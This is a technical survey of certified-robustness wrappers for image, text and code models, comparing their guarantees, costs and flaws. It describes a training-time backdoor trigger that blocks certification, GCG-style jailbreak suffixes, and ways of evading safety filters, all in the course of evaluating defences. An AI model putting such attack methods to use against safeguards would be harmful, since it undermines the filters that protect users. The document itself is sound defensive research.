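Their own attacks plant a backdoor during training. They trained a digit classifier so that a small white square in the corner of a picture would prevent certification. At an L-infinity limit of 0.04, a verifier certified 95.6% of ordinary digits but only 10.5% of those with the square. The tests used methods that bound the network's outputs, not wrappers, but a wrapper could have the same problem if its downloaded base model had a hidden trigger that made its answers unstable under noise or masks.

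The harm from a forced refusal depends on what happens next. A login system can safely deny access and ask the user to try again, but a driverless car in moving traffic has no person to take over, and stopping may be dangerous. Without the defence, though, the same attacker could probably cause a wrong answer, which is often worse.

### People, second models and combined systems

Refused inputs can go to a person if refusals are rare and there is time to wait. A second model is faster, but it has to withstand the same attack. Otherwise the attacker can make the first model refuse and then fool the second.

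Another solution, described in *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024), is a version of PatchCleanser that checks every one-mask copy of the picture, not just those with minority answers. It issues a warning if the copies disagree and none of them keeps its answer under all second masks. An attacker cannot trigger this warning on a picture that was certified when clean, because the copy that hides the patch always passes the check.

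CrossCert compares the outputs of two recovery defences. If both certify the same class for the clean picture, no patch can make them disagree. The system can then guarantee the right label without a warning, a property called unwavering certification. With a vision transformer, it achieved this for up to 44.68% of ImageNet pictures and 78.75% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

Horváth and colleagues' ACES system combines a robust smoothed classifier, whose answers can have certificates, with an accurate ordinary classifier, whose answers have none. A selector sends each picture to the smoothed classifier when the underlying network's predictions have low entropy, meaning that the network is fairly confident, and to the ordinary classifier otherwise.

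The selector must also be robust, or an attacker could send a protected picture to the unprotected model. ACES therefore smooths the selector too. Like Dual Randomized Smoothing, it certifies the smaller of the two radii. If the selector's vote is too close to call, ACES returns an answer only when both classifiers agree and otherwise abstains.

The threshold θ controls how many pictures go to the smoothed classifier. The table shows results on ImageNet.

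| θ | Sent to smoothed classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified at L2 radius 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

With ACES, an owner can use an existing model, unchanged, as the ordinary classifier and choose θ after training. But ACES avoids many refusals by giving answers without protection. At θ = 0.1, more than half of the pictures go to a model that an attacker can easily fool, so the system should tell users which answers have certificates.

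The smoothed classifier in this test was a ResNet-50 trained on noise. The later denoising pipeline of Carlini and colleagues uses no routing, yet it has much higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5 than any row of the table, and its clean accuracy is close to the ordinary classifier's. Routing is therefore less useful at small radii than it was in 2022, though it might still help at larger ones, where smoothing lowers clean accuracy more.

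### How refusals change the reported accuracy

Suppose a system classifies 700 of 1,000 pictures correctly, gets 50 wrong and refuses to answer for 250. Its accuracy is 70% if refusals count as errors and 93.3% if they are left out. If the pictures are under attack and refusals count as successful defences, the figure is 95%. A system could get 100% accuracy on its answers by answering for only one easy picture, so a report should also give the coverage, which is the share of inputs answered (75% here).

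Certified accuracy for randomized smoothing counts refusals as failures. *Robust Privacy* (2026) explains that leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. In its tests of attacks that try to extract private information, however, the smoothed classifier must always return a label, so that an attack can't fail merely because the classifier refused to answer.

Minority Reports counts an alarm as an error on a clean picture but as a success on an attacked one, so its certified accuracy is not comparable with that of a recovery method. This applies to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for single-mask detection, which was a result for Minority Reports. If alarms under attack counted as errors, its guaranteed accuracy would be zero, since the attacker can always force one. Even with those alarms counted as successes, it certified only about as many pictures as PatchCleanser when both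 had a clean accuracy of around 84%.

Researchers in selective prediction also study when a model should answer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes systems that pass uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model, or collect more data. An attacker can target the uncertainty estimate, so *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains a classifier to keep both its label and its uncertainty stable, and aims for a low error rate among the answers it gives under attack. The method requires adversarial training and provides no certificate.

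*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) uses a form of certificate. Its method answers only if every final layer that fits the known labels and satisfies a Lipschitz limit gives the same answer. The error rate among its answers is often low, but it may answer fewer inputs than simpler rules do. The method deals with missing labels rather than attackers. For attacks, the calibrated certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues are closer to what a service needs, because they limit how often, on average, the system accepts an answer that an attacker has changed.

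## What wrappers cost each time the model is used

A wrapper saves a training run but adds computation every time the model is used. An undefended classifier needs one forward pass per picture, while the wrappers described so far need between five and 100,000. The number depends on how the wrapper works and on whether the service returns only a robust answer or also a certificate for that input.

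### Answers and certificates

With randomized smoothing, about 100 noisy copies of an input are usually enough for an answer, but a certificate takes thousands. If the smoothed classifier has a radius of 0.6 at some picture, no change smaller than that can alter its preferred class, even if the service never measures the radius. A service can therefore measure certified accuracy once, on test pictures, and then run only the faster prediction procedure. Its users then don't know which of their own inputs are protected, and using fewer copies makes it easier for an attacker to force a refusal.

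| Defence | Base-model passes per answer | Passes per certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | about 100 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| PatchCleanser with 36 masks | 36 if all answers agree | 666, and the true label |
| Demasked Smoothing (recovery) | 5 | none beyond the answer |
| Network trained with IBP | 1 | about 2 |
| Lipschitz network | 1 | none beyond the answer |

These counts leave out the denoiser in denoised smoothing and the inpainter in Demasked Smoothing, each of which also runs once per copy.

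### How the number of copies limits the radius

Suppose that all n noisy copies of a picture get the same class. The true share pA could still be slightly below 1, because a classifier with a true share of p produces a unanimous vote with probability p^n. The defender can rule out only values of p for which this probability is below the permitted error α. The lower bound on pA is therefore the value at which p^n = α, or

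pA ≥ α^(1/n).

The radius formula of Cohen and colleagues limits the certified radius of any picture to σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), however easy the picture is to classify. The table gives this limit for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and the radius for a picture on which 90% of the copies agree.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
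| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 |

With unlimited copies, the picture with 90% agreement would have a radius of 0.64, so using more than 10,000 copies adds almost nothing. Very large samples mainly increase the radius for pictures on which the vote is nearly unanimous.

The limit explains some of the zeros in published results. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies on ImageNet, which limits the radius to about 0.8 at σ = 0.25. Their certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is therefore 0% at that noise level, and a better denoiser or classifier could not raise it. Stronger noise raises the limit but makes the pictures harder to classify.

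A service that needs only one fixed radius r can work out the smallest useful sample, which is

n = ln α / ln Φ(r/σ), rounded up.

For r = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, this gives 40 copies, all of which must agree. With 100 copies, 95 must agree, with 1,000 about 88%, and with 10,000 about 85%. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 therefore helps only pictures with a vote share between about 85% and 88%, and no sample size lowers the requirement below 84%. For r = 2.0 at the same noise level, even a unanimous vote would need about 218,000 copies. Papers often use 100,000 copies for every picture because they report many radii at once, but a service that needs only a small radius can use far fewer.

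### From passes to seconds

On CIFAR-10, the pipeline of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 noisy copies a second on an A100 data-centre processor, in batches of 1,000. A certificate from 100,000 copies therefore takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test pictures at one noise level takes two weeks on one processor. An answer from 100 copies takes about 0.12 seconds.

For ImageNet, they give a latency of "1.5 seconds per image" at a batch size of 32. It is unclear what this measures, but the time for a batch of 32 noisy copies seems much more likely than the time for a single copy. If it is the time for a batch, a certificate from 10,000 copies takes about eight minutes, and their tests on 1,000 pictures at three noise levels would have taken about 16 processor-days. If it is the time for a single copy, a certificate takes over four hours, and the tests would have taken about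 520 processor-days. It cannot be the time for a whole certificate, because the pipeline would then have to process over 6,000 large pictures a second. On the batch reading, an answer from 100 copies would take about five seconds, which is too slow for many services.

Smoothing is much faster without a denoiser. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites Cohen and colleagues as taking about 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies on an older graphics card. That is about 900 copies a second, compared with about 21 for the denoising pipeline on the A100 if the second reading is right. Part of the difference comes from the denoising pipeline's larger classifier. Even at the higher speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures would take more than 1,500 hours.

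The noisy copies do not depend on one another, so several processors can run them at the same time. This shortens the wait, but the total computation stays the same.

### Counting masks

PatchCleanser needs far fewer passes than smoothing because it makes no statistical estimate. On most unattacked pictures, all 36 one-mask answers are the same, so the defence stops there. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per ImageNet picture, or about 19 milliseconds per mask.

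When the answers disagree, each minority answer requires another 36 passes. If six of the 36 answers are in the minority, the total can reach 36 + 6 × 36 = 252 passes. In the worst case, 35 answers are in the minority and the total is 1,296, which would take about 24 seconds. Reusing the answers for repeated pairs of masks would reduce this to 666 passes. An attacker who can't change the final answer may therefore still be able to slow the service down. Xiang and colleagues describe another version with the same guarantee whose worst case grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but its clean accuracy is lower.

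Certifying a labelled picture requires checking all 666 combinations. The 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet need at most 33 million passes, which would take about a week at the same speed. The actual time is shorter because the check can stop at the first wrong answer. The owner has to do this only once for each version of the model.

Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask must be larger. With four masks, the smallest set tested, each mask has to be 128 pixels wide for the set to cover every position of a 32-pixel patch, and each hides a third of the picture. The time falls to 79 milliseconds. Clean accuracy falls only slightly, from 83.8% to 82.7%, but certified accuracy falls from 62.2% to 44.3%.

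The computation needed grows quickly as attackers get stronger. To cover two separate patches with the same 36 masks, the defender must try every pair, so the first round alone takes 666 passes instead of 36. Checking the certificate then involves more than 66,000 combinations of up to four masks.

### PatchCURE: running part of the network only once

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *PATCHCURE* that many patch defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. On their hardware, an undefended vision transformer processed 191.7 pictures a second, while the most robust version of PatchCleanser processed 2.1. Some older defences, such as PatchGuard, are nearly as fast as an undefended model but much less accurate.

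The PatchCURE defence splits the network into two parts. The first part runs once on the whole picture. The masks then hide regions of its output instead of regions of the picture, so only the second part has to run again for each mask.

For this to work, the patch must be able to affect only a limited area of the first part's output. In an ordinary vision transformer, every layer lets each region of the picture influence all the others, so a patch could corrupt the whole output. Xiang and colleagues restrict the layers of the first part so that information flows only within small groups of regions. The transformer divides a picture into 14 × 14 squares, each 16 pixels wide. One version groups them into seven vertical bands, each two squares wide. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most two bands, so a mask that hides those two removes all of the patch's influence.

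The table shows results on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the picture. The transformer has 12 layers. "Wide bands" are two squares wide, and "narrow bands" are one square wide.

| Defence | Layers run only once | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard | – | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCURE, wide bands | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
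| PatchCURE, wide bands | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, wide bands | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, wide bands | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE, narrow bands | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| PatchCleanser, fastest version | 0 | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 0 | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The fastest PatchCURE version runs almost as fast as the undefended transformer and certifies far more pictures than PatchGuard. Running all 12 layers again for every mask makes it about ten times slower and adds four points of clean accuracy, but less than four of certified accuracy. Certifying many more pictures requires smaller masks, and therefore more of them.

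Xiang and colleagues say that PatchCURE has the best accuracy and robustness at every speed. In their own table, however, the fastest version of PatchCleanser is faster than PatchCURE with narrow bands and certifies slightly more pictures. Their claim holds only because they count PatchCleanser as a version of PatchCURE.

The fast versions of PatchCURE are not wrappers. They restrict the flow of information, which changes the function the network computes, so Xiang and colleagues had to fine-tune the transformer on ImageNet, starting from weights that other researchers had pretrained without labels. During fine-tuning, they hid random portions of the output from the network's first part. They trained ResNet-style networks from scratch. Even before masking, the restriction lowers accuracy from 83.7% to 79.4% with wide bands and 77.4% with narrow ones. An owner who cannot retrain the model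 can use only the slower masking defences.

PatchCURE can also detect attacks instead of recovering the answer. In this mode, the fast version with wide bands reaches 64.7% certified accuracy at 196.8 pictures a second, while Minority Reports with an ordinary transformer reaches 74.3% at 2.5 pictures a second.

### Which kinds of training remove the repeated passes

A classifier trained on noise does not need a denoiser, but it still has to run many times per picture to take a vote. The noise-trained ResNet-50 that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested uses 2,000 passes per picture, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to compute the certificate.

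Lipschitz networks and networks trained only with interval bound propagation (IBP) avoid the repeated passes. Networks trained with MTL-IBP also make each prediction in one pass, but most of their certificates require a slow exact verifier.

Zargarbashi and colleagues compare several one-pass networks with the smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.14. The smoothed network, which uses 2,000 passes, had 56.1% certified accuracy. The two-billion-weight version of LipNeXt had 41.2%, and two small transformers built for certification had 21.7% and 17.3%. The smoothed network needs less than 2,000 times as much computation as LipNeXt, because one pass through LipNeXt takes much more work than one through a ResNet-50.

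### When retraining pays for itself

Retraining has a high cost at the start and a low cost per query, and a wrapper has the reverse. Let T be the computation needed to retrain the model, S the computation needed to set up the wrapper, and c_r and c_w their costs per query. After Q queries, the total costs are T + Qc_r and S + Qc_w. They are equal when

Q = (T − S)/(c_w − c_r).

This example applies the formula to invented numbers. Retraining takes 1,000 processor-hours, or 3.6 million seconds, and the wrapper needs no setup. One pass through the classifier takes 0.01 seconds and one run of the denoiser takes 0.02. The service uses 100 noisy copies for an answer and 10,000 for a certificate, so the wrapper needs 3 seconds per answer and 300 seconds per certificate.

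| Alternative to the wrapper | Break-even if the service only answers | Break-even if it certifies every input |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network, 0.01 seconds per query | 1.2 million queries | 12,000 queries |
| Noise-trained network, no denoiser | 1.8 million queries | 18,000 queries |

At 1,000 queries a day, a service that certifies every answer would offset the training of a Lipschitz network after 12 days. A service that gives answers without certifying them would need more than three years, and by then the owner would probably have replaced the model. Each new version requires another training run, so the comparison depends on how many queries arrive before the next update.

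A masking wrapper with 36 passes takes 0.36 seconds per query, and a retrained model that needs only one pass would make up for its training time after about 10 million queries. Masking wrappers therefore take less total computing time than retraining for many more queries than smoothing wrappers do.

The formula includes only computation, not the engineers' time, the need for training data or any difference in accuracy, which often matters more. If the retrained model misclassifies many more unattacked pictures, its lower computation per query may not be worth much.

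### RRISE: predicting the result of the vote

RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean picture. A single pass through the surrogate then replaces thousands of noisy passes.

1. Run the base model on 10,000 noisy copies of each training picture and record the share of votes for every class.
2. Start the surrogate as a copy of the base model and train its last layers to predict these shares.
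3. On separate pictures, measure how much the surrogate overestimates the winning share, and choose a safety margin δ that covers most of these errors.
4. For a new picture, run the surrogate once. If its highest predicted share is q, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

The safety margin limits the radius much as a small sample does. With σ = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, for example, no picture could get a radius above 0.32, even if the surrogate predicted a unanimous vote.

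Park and colleagues measure the share of test pictures that get the right class and a radius above zero. On CIFAR-10, the share was 70.3% for RRISE and 70.9% for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies. On CIFAR-100, a similar test set with 100 classes, the figures were 33.9% and 34.8%. An earlier surrogate trained with a different loss reached only 17.8% on CIFAR-100, so the choice of loss matters a great deal.

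Preparing the surrogate takes about as much computation as certifying every training picture in the ordinary way, because each one needs the same 10,000 passes. The break-even point is therefore roughly 50,000 certified pictures for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet, the sizes of their training sets.

The break-even point comes later if the alternative is a sampling method that stops early on easy pictures. Two such methods needed an average of 5,883 and 7,281 passes on CIFAR-10, and Park and colleagues report that RRISE uses less total computation than they do after about 210,000 and 180,000 queries, respectively. The break-even formula gives only about 85,000 and 69,000, so their figures probably include something the formula leaves out. Stopping early saves less computation than RRISE does, but it requires no surrogate and can keep the guarantee for each input.

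RRISE gives up that guarantee. Its error probability is an average over pictures like those used to set the margin, and the main experiments allow it to be 25%, compared with the usual 0.1% for smoothing. Park and colleagues allowed ordinary smoothing the same 25%, so the comparison is fair, but few services would accept such a certificate. Their networks were also small and all trained on noise, so the results do not show how well RRISE would work for a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier.

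More seriously, an attacker can target the surrogate. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier is stable around the picture, but the service returns the surrogate's answer, and nothing proves that the surrogate is stable. The safety margin is also valid only for pictures from the same distribution as those used to choose it, which excludes attacked pictures. An attacker might therefore find a change that makes the surrogate predict the wrong class with a large radius. RRISE seems better suited to measuring robustness on many trusted pictures than to checking pictures from strangers.

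### ProxC: an average guarantee that allows for attacks

Zargarbashi and colleagues' method, ProxC, also replaces most of the sampling, but its guarantee covers attacked inputs. It needs no new network and doesn't change the existing model's weights. It only requires choosing a threshold for the model's confidence.

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled pictures typical of those the service will receive, and compute an ordinary smoothing certificate for each.
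2. Add noise to each picture once and record the model's confidence in the picture's usual class.
3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold that approves very few of the pictures without an ordinary certificate.
4. For a new picture, choose the class by a vote of 50 noisy copies. Add noise once more, and approve the answer if the model's confidence in that class is above the threshold.

This takes 51 passes instead of 2,000. The guarantee is that, averaged over future inputs, the service approves an answer that an attacker has changed at most 5% of the time. Because the attacker may also raise the model's confidence, ProxC has to use a stricter limit when it chooses the threshold:

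Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the limit is 1.6%. With 500 pictures, the threshold may let through at most seven that lack an ordinary certificate. At r = 0.5 the limit falls to 0.41%, and ProxC needs at least 244 pictures to approve anything. At r = 1.0 it would need about 7,500.

ProxC first computes ordinary certificates for 500 pictures, which takes a million passes. It saves that many passes after about 500 queries, far fewer than RRISE needs, because RRISE must first process a whole training set.

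The saving reduces the number of certified pictures, especially at larger radii. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. The last two columns are for a vision transformer behind a diffusion denoiser, with ordinary certificates computed from 10,000 copies.

| L2 radius | ResNet-50, smoothing | ResNet-50, ProxC | Transformer, smoothing | Transformer, ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
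| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 55.2% | 47.0% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none | 48.2% | none |

A more thorough version, ProxC-H, uses 20,000 noisy copies of each picture to choose the threshold, but the same 51 passes afterwards. It raised the transformer's certified accuracy to 42.1% at radius 0.5 and 35.1% at radius 0.75. Another version, ProxC-A, needs only one pass because it uses the same noisy copy for both the class and the approval. Its answer is random, so the same picture may get a different class next time.

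The service can also compute an ordinary certificate whenever ProxC rejects a picture. This recovers the lost certificates but saves much less computing time. For the ResNet-50, it took an average of 829 passes at a radius of 0.14 and 1,512 at 0.5, compared with 2,000 for ordinary smoothing. An attacker could remove this saving by causing many rejections.

The 5% limit applies to all inputs taken together, not to each kind of input or to the approved ones alone. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, about 6% of approved pictures lacked an ordinary certificate, but the share was 12% for cats and deer. A picture can lack a certificate even when no attack on it exists, so the true rate of unsafe approvals may be lower. In tests with actual attacks on CIFAR-10, the average rate of false approvals stayed below 2%.

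An average guarantee is much less useful against an attacker who can choose what to submit. The attacker could send only pictures from the weakest classes, which would violate the proof's assumption that the clean pictures come from the usual distribution. The attacker could also keep resubmitting the same altered picture, because ProxC draws new noise each time. If each attempt had a 2% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in 100 attempts would be about 87%.

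Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using ProxC where a small rate of errors is tolerable, for example to audit large datasets or decide which inputs need an ordinary certificate. Where a single false approval could do serious harm, the service still needs a certificate for each input, and smoothing requires thousands of passes to produce each one.

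## Wrappers for language and code models

The owner of an image classifier can usually choose between wrapping and retraining, but for large language models, size and access often rule out retraining. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* that fine-tuning such a model takes a great deal of computation and that many users cannot access its weights. A wrapper avoids both problems, but image wrappers do not carry over directly, because text consists of separate words, and small amounts of Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word.

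### Changing tokens instead of pixels

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can change a text in three basic ways:

- substitution replaces one token with another;
- insertion adds a token;
- deletion removes one.

The threat model specifies which edits the attacker may make, how many and where. Many certificates cover up to r substitutions at any positions, with any replacement words. Insertions matter most for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The well-known GCG attack searches for a string of tokens, usually nonsense, that makes the model comply when appended to a harmful request. The string can be longer than the request, since the attacker doesn't need to hide it.

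A certificate also has to define what stays the same. For a classifier, this is the label. For a safety filter, the certificate only has to guarantee that an attack cannot turn "harmful" into "safe". Free text has no agreed standard, because two good answers may have almost no sentences in common, and changing a single word can make an answer dangerous.

Small changes to pixels rarely change what a picture shows, but replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a short film review changes the correct label. A classifier that labels both versions correctly cannot be certified against one-word substitutions on either, so low certified sizes on short texts are partly unavoidable.

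### Voting over masked text

The usual substitute for Gaussian noise is random masking, which hides a random set of words in each copy before the vote. Suppose the text has L words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker substitutes r words. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(L − r, k)/C(L, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. All other copies are the same as before the attack, so the attacker can influence at most a share Δ of the votes. If the winning class has a share p, its win is safe when

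p − Δ > 0.5.

The table applies this to a 20-word sentence with two words visible in each copy.

| Words changed | Copies showing a changed word | Share the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | more than 60% |
| 3 | 28% | more than 78% |
| 5 | 45% | more than 95% |
| 6 | 52% | impossible |

If each copy shows k of the text's L words, a single changed word appears in k/L of the copies. The defender must therefore hide more than half of the text in each copy to certify even one substitution. A better classifier cannot remove this limit because the proof, as in Gaussian smoothing, must hold for any classifier that would give the same votes.

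Some papers subtract p × Δ instead of Δ, an approximation that Zhang and colleagues adopt from earlier work. In the example, a winner with 80% of the votes would then get a certificate for four words instead of three. But the approximation assumes that the classifier is right no more often on copies that show the attacked words than on the rest. An attacker who picks the most informative words violates this assumption, so the larger radius is estimated rather than proven.

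### Asking the model to fill the gaps

Ordinary language models learn from complete text, and they handle text full of mask symbols badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the same model fill in the gaps before it classifies the text, a method they call self-denoising. It needs an instruction and, for some tasks, a few examples in the prompt, but no training.

A 2023 test of this method used Alpaca, an early open model, to classify film-review sentences (SST-2) and news articles (AG News). Each certificate used 500 masked copies of the text. Each copy took one model call to classify and often another to fill in the masked words, so a certificate could take up to 1,000 calls. When the attacker could change 5% of the words, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than with masking alone on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These gains are apparently relative, and they come from only 100 texts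 per test set.

For the larger certificates, the benefit came from removing the unfamiliar mask symbols, so filling the gaps does not explain the gain on AG News. When a copy hides at least 70% of the words, too few remain to guess from, and the method deletes the mask symbols instead. The best settings on AG News hid at least 70% of the words for every attack size from 3% upwards. On SST-2 they did so from 6% upwards, if not from a smaller size.

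Filling in the hidden words did help against actual attacks. With only 5% of the words hidden, filling them in rather than leaving the mask symbols raised Alpaca's accuracy on SST-2 from 52.5% to 64.5% under a misspelling attack, and from 84.0% to 90.0% on clean text. However, hiding so few words makes it impossible to certify robustness to even one changed word. A follow-up, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), extended the method to jailbreaks.

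Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, argue that the model itself needs training on incomplete text. They fine-tune Llama-3-8B with LoRA on safety-related prompts in which it cannot attend to a random part of the tokens, and then use 100,000 copies per certificate. The argument is plausible, since training on noise helped image classifiers in the same way. But the certificates they report cannot be right. Their preferred setting shows the model 70% of the tokens, so a changed token is visible in 70% of the copies, yet they report a median certified size of eight tokens. The paper's theorem states a looser condition than its proof derives, and a certified size of eight tokens satisfies neither condition.

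### Synonyms instead of masks

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), published at the AAAI-26 conference, avoids the extra call to fill each copy.

1. Ask a language model to cut the text down to a fixed number of important words.
2. Make 1,000 copies in which synonyms from a dictionary replace random words.
3. Group the copies by meaning and keep only the largest group.
4. Classify the copies in that group and take a vote.

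They tested it with GPT-3.5 on 2,000 texts from each dataset, including the GSM8K maths word problems. The table gives the average number of changed words each method reportedly withstands.

| Test set | Masking | Self-denoising | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising, but it still needs up to 1,000 classification calls per input.

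The proof has a gap because the replacement for a hidden word can depend on that word, which, as with inpainting for images, it must not. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the dictionary might replace "thoughtful" with "considerate" and "polite" with "courteous", so the copies of the two texts still differ. The attacker's words can also affect which words survive the first step and which copies form the largest group. The bound includes a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the attacker's assumed influence, but the proof does not establish its value. The figures are therefore better read as estimates of stability. They also count changes to the shortened text, not to the text that the user sent.

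### Renamed identifiers in program code

An attacker who changes arbitrary tokens in a program will usually stop it from compiling. Renaming identifiers, such as variables, is less likely to break the program if the attacker uses the new name everywhere. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the code model CodeBERT correctly detects a defect in a short function. After an attacker renames the parameters `nbits` and `inverse` to `mp3` and `CPUArchState`, CodeBERT no longer detects the defect, although it is still there.

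The ENBECOME wrapper makes 100 copies of the program, edits some of the characters in a random 90% of each copy's identifiers, and takes a vote. Its certificate uses the masking formula, with identifiers in place of words. The average certified size was 1.63 identifiers out of 6.55 in defect detection, and 2.39 out of 8.20 in clone detection, which asks whether two pieces of code do the same thing. With CodeLlama, a larger model from 2023, the average for defect detection was only 1.02.

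Against three attacks on the CodeBERT defect detector, ENBECOME reduced the average success rate from 42.4% to 9.7%, while a retraining method called SPACE reduced it to 27.3%. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed, but it was only about 62% to begin with. SPACE took 37 minutes to train. ENBECOME avoids this training but needs about two seconds per program, including the time to make the copies, so its total running time matches SPACE's training time after roughly 1,100 programs.

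ENBECOME's proof has a weakness similar to CluCERT's. It assumes the selected identifiers are completely hidden, but the method changes only some of their characters. If `CPUArchState` becomes `CPUArchStqte`, most of the name the attacker chose is still visible. The proof also relies on the p × Δ approximation.

A defender could repair the first problem by replacing the selected names with neutral placeholders. If the attacker can only rename identifiers, an even simpler defence is to rename all of them to `v1`, `v2` and so on, in order of appearance. Every consistent renaming then produces the same program text, so the model's answer cannot change and one call is enough. The model would lose the hints that good names provide, and the owner would have to measure how much this reduces accuracy. Neither defence covers an attacker who also restructures the code.

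### Erase-and-check

A safety filter needs a guarantee in only one direction, which allows a much simpler defence. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, which runs a filter on the prompt and on many shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to it. The defence tries every permitted way of erasing up to d tokens, so one of the shortened versions it checks is P itself. Because the filter flags P, the defence rejects the attacked prompt. This proof holds whatever the attacker added and however the filter works. Certified accuracy on harmful prompts therefore equals the filter's ordinary accuracy on them, for any d.

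The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a received prompt of n tokens, it is

- d + 1 if the attacker adds a suffix;
- 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 if the attacker inserts one unbroken block anywhere;
- 1 + C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d) if the attacker scatters single tokens through the prompt.

For 20 tokens with up to three erased, the last formula gives 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 checks. The harmful requests in the experiments averaged about 16 tokens, so adding a 20-token suffix brings the total to about 36.

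| Attack | 20 tokens, up to 3 erased | 36 tokens, up to 20 erased |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 4 | 21 |
| One block | 58 | 531 |
| Scattered tokens | 1,351 | about 55 billion |

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, which they only instructed to judge the prompts, recognised 92% of 520 requests as harmful. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task, recognised all 120 of its test requests. With only 120 examples, its true miss rate could still be about 2.5%. Its training requests also came from AdvBench.

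On its own, the DistilBERT filter missed every harmful request once an attack had added a 20-token suffix. When erase-and-check is wrapped around it, no suffix of that length can hide a request that the filter would otherwise recognise. DistilBERT was up to 20 times as fast as Llama 2. An owner can therefore combine the two approaches by training a small filter for the defence and leaving the large model unchanged.

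A faster version checks only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of the GCG attacks in about 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it provides no certificate.

Erase-and-check covers only added tokens. If the attacker replaces a word of the request, the original no longer appears among the shortened versions. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies safety detectors against substitutions by smoothing with noise that replaces random tokens with other random tokens. It calculates the worst case as a knapsack problem. The worst possible detector gives its correct answers on noisy copies that are likely for the original text but unlikely for the attacked one. The calculation selects these copies until their total probability under the original text matches the observed share of correct answers, then adds up their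 probabilities under the attacked text.

On AdvBench, a smoothed detector based on GPT-4o withstood an average of 2.02 substitutions. A Llama-3-8B detector withstood an average of 6.41 when changes were allowed only in a suffix region. Both averages are far below the 20 added tokens that erase-and-check can handle. Smoothing needs the right answer on a majority of copies, while erase-and-check needs it on only one.

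### Guarantees that assume how attacks behave

Some defences for chat models come with a guarantee that depends on how known attacks behave. SmoothLLM, from 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and has the model answer each one. It then classifies each answer as harmful or harmless and returns one from the majority group. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak suffix always fails once k of its characters have changed.

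Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two older models with seven billion weights, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but their success rate did not fall abruptly to zero. One fitted curve levelled off at about 1.3% and another at 4.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore make a weaker assumption, that at most a share ε of the sufficiently altered copies still produce a jailbreak, and they estimate ε from experiments.

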